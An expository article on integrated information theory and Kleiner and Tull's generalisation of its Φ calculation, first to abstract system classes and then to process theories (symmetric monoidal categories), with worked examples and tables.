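# Category-theoretic and process-theoretic generalizations of integrated information theory

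## What does integrated information theory calculate, and why generalise it?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first published in 2004 and has revised with collaborators several times since. Its central calculation takes a physical system in a particular state, such as a small electronic circuit or (in principle) a brain, and yields a number and a structure. IIT takes the number, Φ ("big phi"), as the amount of consciousness the system has, and the structure as what that consciousness is like. The standard mathematics covers only finite networks of discrete units such as logic gates. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, restated the calculation for any collection of systems with a handful of required features. Tull and Kleiner (2020), in *Integrated Information in Process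 Theories*, then showed how to obtain such collections from category theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with how processes combine.

IIT starts from experience and works towards its physical basis, whereas most scientific work on consciousness starts from the brain and looks for the activity that goes with experience. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) introduced version 3.0 of the theory in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. They begin with properties that they think every experience has, then ask what a physical system would need to be like to have matching properties. One such property is unity. Seeing a red triangle, for example, is different from seeing a colourless triangle plus a shapeless patch of red. On their account, the physical counterpart of unity is a set of elements that, as a whole, constrains its own past and future in a way that its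 parts taken separately do not.

Together, these constraints form the system's cause-effect structure. IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to the cause-effect structure of a certain set of elements in its current state, rather than something the structure produces or accompanies. One can run the calculation without believing this. Tull and Kleiner point out that researchers have used the same methods to study autonomy and causation in simple information-processing systems. For those purposes, Φ only measures how integrated a system is.

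### The calculation in version 3.0

The calculation needs a list of elements and a rule for how they change. Oizumi and colleagues analyse three elements of a six-element network: an OR gate (A), an AND gate (B) and an XOR gate (C). Each gate is on (1) or off (0), so the three together have eight possible states. The transition table is made by putting them into each state in turn and recording which state follows, or with what probability, while the other three elements are held fixed in their actual states as background conditions. This rule for how each state leads to the next is called the time evolution, T.

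Now suppose that A is on. A turns on if at least one of its inputs, B and C, was on a step earlier, so B and C cannot both have been off. IIT starts by treating all previous states as equally likely, so the three remaining states of the pair each have probability 1/3. This distribution is the *cause repertoire* of A over B and C. Here A is the *mechanism*, the set of elements whose present state constrains the past or future of the *purview*, which is the pair BC. The *effect repertoire* is the corresponding distribution over the purview's next states, calculated by fixing the mechanism in its present state and randomising the inputs from all other elements in the system.

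Version 3.0 compares such distributions with the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as heaps of earth sitting on the possible states. The distance is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other, where shifting some earth costs the amount shifted times the number of gates whose state has to flip. The figures for the example are easy to work out by hand:

| Previous state of B, C | Nothing known | Given that A is on | Given that A is on, with C split off |
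|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Turning the second column into the third means moving 1/12 from the state 00 to each of the other three, a total distance of 1/3. This measures how much A, by being on, constrains its past. To measure integration, IIT compares the third column with what remains after a split. The last column shows the result of splitting off C, so that A constrains B alone and C is random. Getting there from the third column means moving 1/6 of the probability from 01 to 00, which flips one gate, so the distance is 1/6. Splitting off B also gives 1/6, by symmetry, and separating A from both gives 1/3. IIT takes the smallest of these distances, so the integration of this repertoire, *small phi* (φ), is 1/6.

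Each possible purview gets a φ in this way, and the purview with the largest φ is the mechanism's core cause. (In this example there is a tie, since B alone and C alone also reach 1/6. Kleiner and Tull observe that the theory does not guarantee a unique maximum.) The same search on the effect side gives the core effect, and the mechanism's φ is the smaller of their two φ values. Oizumi and colleagues take the smaller value because a gate might receive inputs from the system and send nothing back. An outside observer could learn something about the system's past from the gate's state, but the gate would make no difference to the system, so they do not want it to count.

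A group of gates can also be a mechanism if the gates do something jointly. For example, one gate might turn on when an even number of its inputs are on, and another when a majority are. If the two share the same four inputs and both are on, then all four inputs must have been on, which does not follow from the state of either gate alone. If some third gate also depends on the pair jointly, the pair has a φ above zero. IIT uses the term "concept" for a mechanism with a φ above zero, together with its core cause and core effect.

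The second half of the calculation applies the same test to the whole system of three gates. The system has seven mechanisms (three single gates, three pairs, and all three together), and their concepts make up its cause-effect structure. A *directional cut* divides the gates into two groups and replaces the first group's influence on the second with noise, while leaving influence in the other direction unchanged. This gives a new transition table and therefore new concepts. One then compares each concept before and after the cut, weights the difference by the concept's φ, and adds up the results. Three gates allow six such cuts, and Φ is the smallest of the six totals.

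To determine which elements belong to the conscious system, IIT computes Φ for every subset of the elements. The subset with the largest Φ is the *major complex*, which is conscious according to the theory. Oizumi and colleagues hold that an experience has definite borders and excludes all others over the same elements, so any subset that overlaps the major complex has no experience of its own. A separate group of elements can still form a minor complex.

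### Version 4.0 and the theory's standing

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, kept the identity claim and changed much of the arithmetic. They replaced the earth mover's distance with a measure called intrinsic difference, which they argue is the only one consistent with the theory's postulates. They apply it to one specific cause state and one specific effect state, whereas version 3.0 compared whole distributions. They also added relations to the cause-effect structure, which record where the causes and effects of different mechanisms overlap. Most importantly, they divided two roles that Φ used to have. System phi (φ<sub>s</sub>) now picks out the complex, and Φ, the sum of the φ values of everything in the structure, gives the amount of consciousness. In one of their examples φ<sub>s</sub> is 0.13 for a set of three units and 0.17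 for a pair inside it, so the pair is the complex. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), which first set out φ<sub>s</sub>, keeps the cuts directional but allows more than two parts, each of which loses its inputs, its outputs or both. Version 4.0 keeps much of the underlying set-up, including discrete time steps, finitely many states, and elements whose next states are statistically independent given the present one. Kleiner and Tull worked from version 3.0, since 4.0 did not yet exist.

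The theory remains controversial. In 2025 a group of critics signing as "IIT-Concerned" used it to ask what makes a theory of consciousness unscientific, and Tononi and his colleagues replied in the same journal. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, see merit in the approach but serious problems in its mathematics. The best evidence for IIT comes from experiments that stimulate the brain magnetically and record the electrical response. In conscious people the response is varied and spreads across the cortex, while in deep sleep and under anaesthesia it stays local and stereotyped. Barrett and colleagues find this encouraging, but note that weaker versions of IIT, and arguably some rival theories, fit the results equally well. The index that summarises these recordings is also only a proxy for Φ. They argue that Φ itself has no defined value for a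 brain, and that nobody has computed it for any real physical system, only for toy networks.

### The verdict on digital computers

Proponents of IIT conclude that conventional digital computers are not conscious to any significant degree, whatever program they run. This is because Φ depends on how a machine's physical elements constrain one another, not on the function it computes, so two machines with the same behaviour can have completely different values of Φ. Barrett and colleagues therefore describe IIT as a non-computational theory.

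The first support for the verdict comes from one-way circuits, in which influence crosses some dividing line in only one direction. A directional cut that blocks influence in the opposite direction leaves the transition table unchanged, because there was no such influence to block. The concepts therefore stay the same, and the distance is zero. Since Φ is the minimum over all cuts, Φ = 0. Oizumi and colleagues use this to construct what they call true "zombies", one-way systems that behave exactly like a conscious complex but have no experience.

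But an ordinary computer as a whole is not a one-way circuit, because its registers and memory feed results back into later steps. For this case, the second argument is that, at the level of gates, clocked hardware breaks up into many small complexes, each with a small Φ, and no large complex contains them all. Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues argued for this in 2024 with a simulated stored-program computer. The qualifier "to any significant degree" is needed because, according to the theory, even a tiny complex is minimally conscious.

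Both arguments are precise calculations, but they are about idealised gates. A real chip consists of transistors, which consist of charges and fields, so applying the result to a physical computer means assuming that gates are the right elements to count. The first argument also depends on cutting connections in only one direction. If a cut had to sever both directions, it would block some connections in a one-way circuit, and the argument for Φ = 0 would fail. Such dependencies are hard to see while the theory is defined only for networks of gates.

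### Why generalise

Kleiner and Tull give two reasons for their project. First, the literature on IIT explains the algorithm mostly through examples, and they complain that this hides its mathematical structure and makes it harder to analyse. Second, if IIT is a fundamental theory of consciousness, it should apply to whatever physics describes, but its mathematics applies only to systems with a finite number of elements, each with a discrete set of states, that update in discrete steps. The system must also be Markovian, which means that the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state.

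Few natural systems are like that. A neuron's membrane voltage varies continuously, and brain activity has memory at the scales at which people usually model it. Barrett and colleagues add that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields evolving in continuous time.

A network of on-off units could approximate a brain for many purposes, much as meteorologists model the atmosphere by dividing it into cells. IIT has difficulty justifying discrete models this way because it identifies Φ with the amount of experience a system has. If that identity holds, Φ cannot depend on how a modeller divides the system, and Albantakis and colleagues themselves insist that the quantity and quality of existence must be independent of any observer. Calling the discrete value an approximation also requires a definition of Φ for the continuous system, since otherwise there is no true value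 for it to be close to.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong" IIT, which asserts the identity for every physical system, from "weak" IIT, which only looks for informative correlations between brain dynamics and experience. A formalism that works for convenient models is enough for weak IIT, so only strong IIT needs a generalisation. Strong IIT is also the version that has implications for whether computers are conscious.

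In 2018 the physicists Paolo Zanardi, Michael Tomka and Lorenzo Campos Venuti proposed a quantum version of IIT, with quantum systems in place of gates. Tull and Kleiner call it a major motivation for their work. The original and quantum versions share an algorithm but differ in their physics, so it is natural to ask which features of the physics the algorithm depends on.

Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull did much of the work in 2018 and 2019, when Kleiner was at the Leibniz University of Hanover and Tull was at the University of Oxford. Tull presented the project at the Models of Consciousness conference in Oxford in September 2019, in a talk titled *Generalised integrated information theories*. Preprints of two papers followed in February 2020, and both papers were published in 2021. *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (Kleiner and Tull, 2021) appeared in *Frontiers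 in Applied Mathematics and Statistics* on 4 June. Its companion (Tull and Kleiner, 2021) appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Science* with the added subtitle "Towards Categorical IIT".

The first paper treats IIT as a map from systems to experiences and lists the structure each must have. For the calculation, a system needs states, subsystems, ways of cutting, and a cause and an effect repertoire. Version 3.0 and quantum IIT are then two instances of a single definition. The paper leaves open where the subsystems, cuts and repertoires come from, and allows any that have the right form. It also sketches repertoires for continuous time and for systems with memory, though Barrett and colleagues argue that the problem with memory persists.

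The second paper supplies much of what the first leaves open. It starts from a *process theory*, a theory of systems and of processes that can be run one after another or side by side, which mathematicians call a symmetric monoidal category. Classical probability and quantum theory are both examples. Given a process theory C with a few extra features, Tull and Kleiner build a generic integrated information theory, IIT(C), that defines cuts and repertoires the same way whatever the physics. For quantum processes, it yields the theory of Zanardi and his colleagues. For classical processes, it yields only what Tull and Kleiner call a toy model of version 3.0. One difference from version 3.0 is that cuts in IIT(C) are symmetric, meaning they sever influence in both directions at once.

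## What structure does the calculation need?

Oizumi and colleagues describe the version 3.0 calculation in terms of gates and probability tables, but most of its steps use few of the specific properties of gates and tables. Finding a φ, for example, takes something to split, a list of ways to split it, and a distance between the whole and the split version. Kleiner and Tull kept only what each step uses. In their definition, anyone proposing a theory supplies a collection of systems and the repertoires for each, and a fixed algorithm turns these into an experience for every system in every state. They call any theory that results a *generalised IIT*.

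Kleiner and Tull wanted only to recover version 3.0 of the theory, and they "neither motivate nor criticize" its structures as a model of consciousness.

### Systems

The first input is a *system class*, written Sys. Each system S in the class has to come with four things:

1. a set of states, St(S);
2. for each state s, a set of subsystems, each of which is itself a member of Sys and has its own state whenever S is in s;
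3. a set of decompositions, D<sub>S</sub>, including a trivial one, written 1, that leaves the system whole;
4. for each decomposition z, a *cut system* S<sup>z</sup>, again a member of Sys, with a corresponding cut state.

Subsystems serve as mechanisms, purviews, and candidates for the major complex. The decompositions list the possible splits, and S<sup>z</sup> is what remains of S after the split z. Subsystems and cut systems are also members of the class, so the same algorithm can run on them. Subsystems depend on the state because version 3.0 holds the surrounding elements fixed as background conditions. With a different background, the same two gates follow a different rule, so they count as a different system.

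The calculation also has some smaller requirements. Every system must have an empty system, I, among its subsystems. The number of subsystems must be finite and must stay the same when the state changes or the system is cut. This last condition is needed to compare the mechanisms of a cut system one by one with those of the original.

The list does not include elements, so a subsystem need not be a subset of anything, and a decomposition need not correspond to a subsystem. The states need only form a set, which need not be finite or built from bits. More surprisingly, the list also leaves out the time evolution T. In version 3.0, T determines the cut systems and the repertoires, but the rest of the calculation never uses it directly. A cut is an assignment of one system to another, and the definition does not require it to remove any influence.

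### Experiences

The output of the calculation is a member of an *experience space*. This is a set E in which every member e has an intensity ‖e‖, every two members e and f have a distance d(e, f), and one can multiply any member by a number r to get another member r · e. Intensities, distances and multipliers are all numbers from zero upwards, and the multiplication obeys three rules:

‖r · e‖ = r‖e‖,  r · (s · e) = (rs) · e,  1 · e = e.

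The intensity eventually becomes Φ. The distance measures how much difference a split makes. Rescaling lets the algorithm set an experience's intensity to another value without changing its character.

The distance does not have to be a metric in the mathematical sense. A metric is symmetric, is zero only between identical things, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. The distance that Kleiner and Tull use to recover version 3.0 breaks all three rules. There, the basic building blocks are pairs (p, r), where p is a probability distribution and r an intensity, and the distance between two pairs is

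d((p, r), (q, t)) = r · d(p, q),

with the earth mover's distance on the right. The second intensity, t, plays no part. If r is 1 and t is 1/2, the distance from the first pair to the second is twice the distance back. A pair with intensity zero is at distance zero from everything, and changing only the intensity counts as no change at all.

This is hard to reconcile with a proposal Kleiner and Tull make later in the same paper. Critics have objected that IIT's choice of distance is partly arbitrary, and that different choices give different amounts and kinds of consciousness. Kleiner and Tull answer that the distance between two experiences should reflect how similar they seem to the person having them. They think this is feasible for colours, which have established formulas for perceived difference. But the version 3.0 distance is hard to interpret this way, because it would make a faint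 experience and a vivid one of the same shape indistinguishable, and would make the similarity of two experiences depend on which one comes first. Their proposal is therefore better read as advice for choosing a new distance than as a defence of the version 3.0 distance.

IIT builds experiences out of smaller pieces, so the definition also needs a way to combine spaces. In a product of two experience spaces, the distance between two pairs is the sum of the distances between their members, the intensity of a pair is the larger of its members' intensities, and rescaling a pair rescales both members. Kleiner and Tull use the same definition of an experience space at every level, from single repertoires to a complete experience.

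### Repertoires

For each system S, one next chooses an experience space PE(S), whose members Kleiner and Tull call proto-experiences. For each mechanism M and purview P, one then specifies two proto-experiences, the cause repertoire caus(M, P) and the effect repertoire eff(M, P) in the present state. In version 3.0, these are probability distributions with intensity 1.

A repertoire also has to come with its split versions. If D is a set of possible splits, Kleiner and Tull define a decomposition of e over D as a function ē that assigns a member of the experience space to each split, with the sole condition that

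ē(1) = e.

A split of a repertoire consists of one decomposition of the mechanism and one of the purview. In the earlier OR-gate example, e is the cause repertoire of A over B and C. If z is the split that keeps A with B and leaves C with no mechanism, then ē(z) is the last column of that table.

The definition does not say how to obtain ē(z) from e, or even that one can. In version 3.0 one computes it from T. If a split divides M into M₁ and M₂, and P into P₁ and P₂, the split cause repertoire is the product

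caus′(M₁, P₁) · caus′(M₂, P₂) · caus′(∅, P<sup>⊥</sup>).

Here caus′ is the cause repertoire over a purview alone, ∅ is the empty mechanism, and P<sup>⊥</sup> is everything outside the purview. The last factor extends the repertoire to the rest of the system, using the distribution one would expect knowing nothing about its present state. Every repertoire is then a distribution over the whole system, so one can compare repertoires with different purviews in the same space. For a similar reason, a system and its cut versions must have the same PE(S).

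### From repertoires to Φ

The algorithm rests on one operation. Given any e with split versions, its *integration level* is the distance to the nearest of them:

φ(e) = min d(e, ē(z)), taken over all z in D except 1.

*Integration scaling* then sets the intensity of e to its integration level:

ι(e) = φ(e) · ê, where ê = e/‖e‖.

If ‖e‖ is zero, ê is e itself. Scaling a pair gives both members an intensity equal to the smaller of their two integration levels. This rule keeps a gate with inputs but no outputs from counting.

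If every subsystem has one such e, the *core* of the collection is the subsystem whose e has the largest φ. Kleiner and Tull make the empty system the core if no maximum exists, but they give no rule for ties.

The first use of these operations is at the level of mechanisms. Fix a mechanism M and consider its cause repertoires over every purview. The core of this collection is the core cause, P<sup>c</sup>, and the effect repertoires likewise have a core effect, P<sup>e</sup>. Scaling the pair of repertoires at these purviews gives the concept of M:

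C(M) = (φ(M) · caus(M, P<sup>c</sup>), φ(M) · eff(M, P<sup>e</sup>)).

The concept takes this form when the repertoires start with intensity 1. In that case, φ(M) is both the smaller of the two integration levels and the intensity of the concept. Tull and Kleiner describe a concept more simply as a triple of the two repertoires and φ(M).

The concepts of all mechanisms together form the system's *Q-shape*, Q(S). Every cut system has a Q-shape too, so each decomposition z has a corresponding Q(S<sup>z</sup>). The Q-shape is thus another object with split versions, and one can apply the same operations to it. (For this to fit the definition, the trivial cut must return the original system. That holds in version 3.0, although the list of conditions on a system class omits it.) One finds the integration level of the Q-shape of every subsystem. The core of this collection is the major complex,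 and its scaled Q-shape is the experience of S in state s:

E(S, s) = ι(Q(M*)), where M* is the major complex,

Φ(S, s) = ‖E(S, s)‖.

The intensity Φ of an experience is its quantity, and the same experience rescaled to intensity 1 is its quality. A generalised IIT maps each system to a space of possible experiences, and each state of the system to one experience in that space.

*On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* counts six nested minimisations and maximisations in the calculation of Φ in version 3.0. Kleiner and Tull's version is shorter mainly because it treats a single repertoire and a whole Q-shape in the same way. Both are members of an experience space and have split versions, so integration means the same thing for each.

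The comparison of Q-shapes is easier to follow written out. In version 3.0, the distance between the system and its cut version is the sum, over all mechanisms M, of

φ(M) × (distance between the cause repertoires before and after the cut + distance between the effect repertoires before and after the cut).

The repertoires before and after the cut are each taken at their own core purviews. The weight φ(M) comes from the uncut system, because the distance does not depend on the second intensity, which belongs to the cut system.

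### A loop of two units

A small example shows all the steps. Take two binary units, X and Y. At each step X copies Y, and Y takes the opposite of X's value:

x′ = y,  y′ = not x.

With X written first, the system cycles through 00 → 01 → 11 → 10 → 00. Suppose it is now in state 00.

The first mechanism to consider is X, which is off. X copies Y, so Y must have been off one step ago, but X itself could have been on or off. The cause repertoire of X over Y therefore puts 1/2 on the previous state 00 and 1/2 on 10. Separating X from Y removes the constraint and leaves 1/4 on each of the four states. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 1/4 from 00 to 01 and 1/4 from 10 to 11. Each move flips one unit, so the distance is 1/2.

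The purview X has φ = 0 because X's present state does not constrain its own past. The purview of both units also has φ = 0 because splitting X off from it does not change the distribution. The core cause is therefore Y, with φ = 1/2. On the effect side, X being off means that Y will be on, which gives φ = 1/2 by the same arithmetic.

Similarly, Y is off and takes the opposite of X's previous value, so X was on. X will copy Y, so X will be off.

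| Mechanism | Cause | Effect | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y was off | Y will be on | 1/2 |
| Y | X was on | X will be off | 1/2 |
| X and Y together | nothing beyond the above | nothing beyond the above | 0 |

Together, units X and Y fix the whole previous state (10) and the whole next state (01). But splitting the pair so that X constrains only Y and Y constrains only X reproduces both repertoires exactly, so φ = 0. Smaller purviews also give φ = 0, so the pair adds no concept.

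Cutting the influence of Y on X makes X's next value random, while Y still responds to X. X's present state then carries no information about the past, so its cause repertoire becomes uniform, at distance 1/2 from the original. Its effect repertoire stays the same, so X contributes 1/2 × (1/2 + 0) = 1/4. Y keeps its cause but loses its effect, which contributes another 1/4. The pair has weight zero, so the total is 1/2. By symmetry the opposite cut also gives 1/2, so the integration level of the Q-shape is 1/2.

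To find the major complex, one must also test each unit alone, with the other held at 0. X alone would go to 0 whatever its previous state, so it constrains nothing. Y alone would always go to 1, yet Y is now 0, so its present state has no possible past. In such cases, Kleiner and Tull give the cause repertoire intensity zero, which makes its distance from everything zero, and therefore its φ is zero too. Neither unit has a concept by itself, so the major complex is the pair, with Φ = 1/2.

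The last step rescales the Q-shape to intensity Φ, which is 1/2. The Q-shape's intensity is the largest φ among its concepts, which is already 1/2, so the rescaling changes nothing. The experience consists of the two concepts in the table.

The other three states also give Φ = 1/2 but have different repertoires, so the four experiences have the same quantity and differ in quality. In state 01, X's concept is the same as in state 00 and Y's is reversed. In state 11, both are reversed. With the distance defined above, the experience in state 00 is at distance 1 from the experience in 01 or 10, and at distance 2 from the one in 11.

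If IIT's central claim is right, this loop has a minimal amount of consciousness. Oizumi and colleagues accept such consequences. Their "minimally conscious" photodiode is also a loop of two elements. One detects light, and the other stores the detector's last state and makes the detector more sensitive to light at the next step. However, the value 1/2 depends on how the four states are divided into two units, so relabelling the same cycle can change it.

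### Splits that change nothing

The calculation above left out one split that the published definition includes. Kleiner and Tull take the minimum over all decompositions except 1. For version 3.0, the decompositions are all the ways to divide the set of elements N into two parts, and 1 is the pair (N, ∅). The order of the parts determines the direction of the cut, so (∅, N) is a separate decomposition, and the minimum includes it. Cutting between the empty set and N doesn't change the system, so the distance is zero and the definition, read literally, gives Φ = 0 for every system of this kind. The wording is the same in Kleiner and Tull's preprint.

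The problem also affects single repertoires. For X as mechanism and Y as purview, there are four combinations:

| X goes in | Y goes in | Result | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| first part | first part | still together | 0 |
| first part | second part | separated | 1/2 |
| second part | first part | separated | 1/2 |
| second part | second part | still together | 0 |

The definition excludes only the combination with both in the first part, so the combination with both in the second part stays in the minimum and makes φ zero.

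Tull and Kleiner's companion paper has a related difficulty. It calls both "everything, nothing" and "nothing, everything" trivial, then takes the minimum over pairs of decompositions that are "not both trivial, i.e. equal to 1". This excludes only the pair in which both equal 1, so the combination with both units in the second part is again included. Excluding every combination of trivial decompositions would be no better, because for single units that removes all four rows, including the two that separate X from Y.

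Leaving (∅, N) out of the inputs works for cuts of the whole system, but it would give X and Y only one decomposition each, with no way to separate them. The simplest repair is to change the minimum itself, so that it skips every split that keeps the mechanism and the purview whole and on the same side. For system cuts, it should skip the split into "everything" and "nothing", in either order. A single unit then has no cut left to minimise over, so one has to set its Φ to zero by convention.

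This looks like a wording error rather than a flaw in the theory, because Kleiner and Tull clearly intend to reproduce version 3.0, where Φ is often positive. But anyone who programs the definition exactly as written will always get zero.

### When a concept vanishes

A second discrepancy changes the result for the two-unit loop. After the cut from Y to X, X still has an effect but no longer has a cause. The smaller of its two φ values is zero, so its concept vanishes. Kleiner and Tull's distance compares the cause and effect halves separately, so it counts the loss of the cause but no change in the effect, even though the effect belongs to a concept of intensity zero.

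*PyPhi* (Mayner, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) describes the reference software for version 3.0. The software lists only concepts with φ above zero, so after the cut there is no concept of X left to compare with the original. According to Kleiner and Tull, the paper's supplement adds a step that compares the original concept with a "null concept" made up of the unconstrained repertoires of the cut system. Kleiner and Tull did not find this step in the other papers they considered, and they left it out. They note that one could include it by adding a special point to the experience space and adjusting the distance.

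With the null concept, X and Y each lose both halves and contribute 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2. The total is 1, twice the earlier value, and the opposite cut again gives the same total. The final rescaling then doubles the intensity of both concepts.

The null concept seems closer to the reasoning behind IIT. If a mechanism needs both a cause and an effect within the system to count, then losing either one should remove the whole concept. Kleiner and Tull's rule is simpler and needs no special case. The choice affects only concepts that a cut destroys, not those it alters, so it is more than a change of units. Using the null concept can therefore raise Φ for one subsystem and leave it unchanged for another. Since the major complex is the subsystem with the largest Φ, the two rules could in principle give different answers about which part of a system is conscious. This difference is an exception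 to Kleiner and Tull's claim to recover version 3.0 precisely.

### What stays fixed and what one can choose

Every generalised IIT uses the same algorithm. The systems, the cuts, the repertoires with their split versions, and the distances are all inputs. The two-unit loop shows how much depends on them:

| Choice of inputs | Φ by Kleiner and Tull's rule | Φ with the null concept |
|---|---|---|
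| Directional cuts, flipping a unit costs 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Symmetric cuts, flipping a unit costs 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Directional cuts, flipping a unit costs 2 | 2 | 4 |

A symmetric cut severs both connections, so each unit loses its cause and its effect, and the two rules agree. Doubling the distance assigned to a flip multiplies Φ by four, because that distance enters both φ(M) and the distance that φ(M) weights. An absolute value of Φ therefore means little unless the scale of the distance is also known. The ratio of two systems' Φ values is safer to interpret, if both use the same scale.

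The definition also allows absurd inputs. If every cut returns the original system, Φ is zero everywhere in version 3.0's experience space, and the result still satisfies the definition. The repertoires called "cause" and "effect" need not describe causation either. Tull and Kleiner acknowledge that they have imposed almost no requirements on them, and that a proper theory should have axioms that give the repertoires a causal meaning and, ideally, leave only one possible choice.

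This freedom limits what one can prove about all generalised IITs at once. Even the argument that Φ is zero whenever some real cut changes nothing depends on the distance from an experience to itself being zero. This holds in Kleiner and Tull's examples, but it is not among the conditions for an experience space.

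## How are systems, cuts and causes defined in a process theory?

Kleiner and Tull's definition of a generalised IIT requires the user to supply the systems, cuts and repertoires. Tull and Kleiner construct them from a process theory, a language for describing how processes combine, regardless of what the systems are made of. A definition in this language applies to any theory of physics that can be expressed in it. Kleiner, Tull and colleagues count this neutrality about the underlying physics as a major benefit in a later research proposal, *Categorical Theories of Consciousness*, and plan to treat other theories of consciousness in the same way.

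### Objects, processes and diagrams

A process theory consists of objects and processes. An object is a type of physical system, such as a bit or a qubit (the quantum counterpart of a bit). A process f from A to B turns a system of type A into one of type B. In a diagram, objects are wires and processes are boxes, with inputs at the bottom and outputs at the top.

Processes combine in two ways. If f goes from A to B and g goes from B to C, joining them along the wire B gives a process g ∘ f from A to C, which means "f, then g". Any two processes can also run side by side. If h goes from C to D, running it beside f gives f ⊗ h, which goes from A ⊗ C to B ⊗ D, where A ⊗ C is the object consisting of A and C together.

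Every object has an identity process, id, which does nothing and is drawn as a bare wire. There is also a trivial object I, drawn as empty space, and a process that swaps two wires. These are part of the structure of a symmetric monoidal category, whose axioms let boxes slide along their wires without changing the overall process, as long as the connections stay the same. For example, when f and h act on separate wires, it makes no difference which happens first. Showing this in algebra requires applying an equation, but both sides of that equation are the same diagram.

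A process with no input is a *state*, and a process with no output is an *effect*. One can think of a state as a way of preparing a system and an effect as an observation (unrelated to IIT's effect repertoires). In the theories relevant here, applying an effect to a state gives the probability of making that observation on a system in that state.

### Noise, discarding and reversal

IIT's calculations repeatedly ignore some elements and randomise others, so Tull and Kleiner require two extra things of every object A: a discarding effect, disc<sub>A</sub>, which throws the system away, and a completely mixed state, mix<sub>A</sub>, which is pure noise. Discarding A ⊗ B is the same as discarding A and B separately, and likewise for noise.

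A process f from A to B is *causal* if

disc<sub>B</sub> ∘ f = disc<sub>A</sub>,

which means that if one throws away the output of f, it makes no difference that f ever happened. For classical processes, this says that the probabilities of the possible outputs add up to 1. A process is *co-causal* if it turns noise into noise:

f ∘ mix<sub>A</sub> = mix<sub>B</sub>.

Many process theories also have a *dagger*, which turns each process f from A to B into a process f† from B to A. Applying the dagger twice gives back f, but f† need not undo f. For example, resetting a bit to 0 has a dagger, although no process can recover the bit's earlier value.

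Tull and Kleiner use three main examples:

| | Class | Quant | CStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | finite sets | finite-dimensional complex Hilbert spaces | finite-dimensional C*-algebras |
| Processes | tables of non-negative numbers f(a, b) | completely positive maps between operators | completely positive maps |
| A ⊗ B | pairs (a, b) | tensor product | tensor product |
| States | a weight for each element | density matrices, of any total weight | positive elements |
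| Discarding | add up the weights | take the trace | take the trace |
| Completely mixed state | 1/n for each of n elements | identity matrix divided by the dimension | identity divided by its trace |
| Causal processes | tables of probabilities | trace-preserving maps | trace-preserving maps |
| Dagger | swap rows and columns | Hermitian adjoint | Hermitian adjoint |

A Hilbert space describes the pure states of a quantum system, and density matrices also describe states that involve ordinary uncertainty. A completely positive map sends quantum states to quantum states, apart from a possible change in their total weight, even when it acts on only part of a larger system. One can picture a finite-dimensional C*-algebra as a set of block-diagonal matrices. A single block gives a quantum system, and blocks of size one give a classical set. Several larger blocks give a mixture of the two, such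 as a qubit next to an ordinary bit. CStar therefore contains both Class and Quant.

The calculation also needs a distance between the causal states of each object. In Class this is the earth mover's distance, with any two different elements of a set at distance 1. Version 3.0 needs a variant of Class whose sets have their own distances, so that the distance between two elements can be the number of gates whose values differ.

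### Splitting an object

A *decomposition* of an object S is a pair of objects A and A′ together with a reversible process that turns S into A ⊗ A′. Both this process and its inverse must be causal and co-causal. In Class, a decomposition gives each element of S a pair of coordinates.

A set of four elements, for example, decomposes into two bits in three ways, ignoring the order of the bits and the names of their values. If one decomposition consists of bits X and Y, the second consists of X and whether X and Y agree, and the third consists of Y and whether they agree. The set itself doesn't determine which decomposition to use, so a decomposition is extra information about a system.

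Each decomposition (A, A′) has a complement, (A′, A). Every object S has two trivial decompositions, 1 = (S, I) and 0 = (I, S), which put everything on one side. A *decomposition set* D is any collection of decompositions of S that contains 1 and the complement of each of its members. The theory uses only the splits in D.

The usual way to construct a decomposition set is to start with a list of elements. If S is S₁ ⊗ … ⊗ S<sub>n</sub>, then each subset of the elements gives a decomposition of S into that subset and the rest, for a total of 2<sup>n</sup>. A decomposition set D for S also determines one for each part A of S, which contains the ways of splitting A that extend to a split of S in D.

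### Systems, subsystems and cuts

A *system* is a triple (S, D, T), where S is an object, D is a decomposition set for S, and T is a causal process from S to itself that describes the system's time evolution. The general definition did not include T, but here T determines the subsystems, the cuts and the repertoires.

To define a subsystem, take a decomposition (C, C′) from D and a state s of the whole system. Discarding C from s leaves the present state of C′, s|<sub>C′</sub>. The subsystem C then evolves by

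T|<sub>C</sub> = (id<sub>C</sub> ⊗ disc<sub>C′</sub>) ∘ T ∘ (id<sub>C</sub> ⊗ s|<sub>C′</sub>).

The formula omits the reversible processes that split S and rejoin it. Read from right to left, it sets C′ to its present state, applies T to the whole system, and discards the resulting state of C′. This is how version 3.0 holds the surrounding elements fixed as background conditions.

In version 3.0 every gate is definitely on or off, but a state in Class can be any probability distribution, in which case the definition loses some information. Suppose two bits X and Y are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Discarding X leaves Y completely random, so the subsystem X evolves next to a random Y even though the two bits always agree in the actual state.

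The *symmetric cut* uses the same formula with noise in place of the present state of C′:

T<sub>C</sub> = (id<sub>C</sub> ⊗ disc<sub>C′</sub>) ∘ T ∘ (id<sub>C</sub> ⊗ mix<sub>C′</sub>).

T<sub>C′</sub> is the corresponding process for the other part, and the cut system evolves by running the two side by side:

T<sup>(C, C′)</sup> = T<sub>C</sub> ⊗ T<sub>C′</sub>.

After a symmetric cut, each part responds to its own previous state and to noise, but not to the other part. In the earlier two-unit loop, each unit responds only to the other, so both become random after the cut. Besides influence between the parts, the cut removes any correlation between the random outputs that a single run of T would give C and C′, because the two halves of the cut system come from separate runs.

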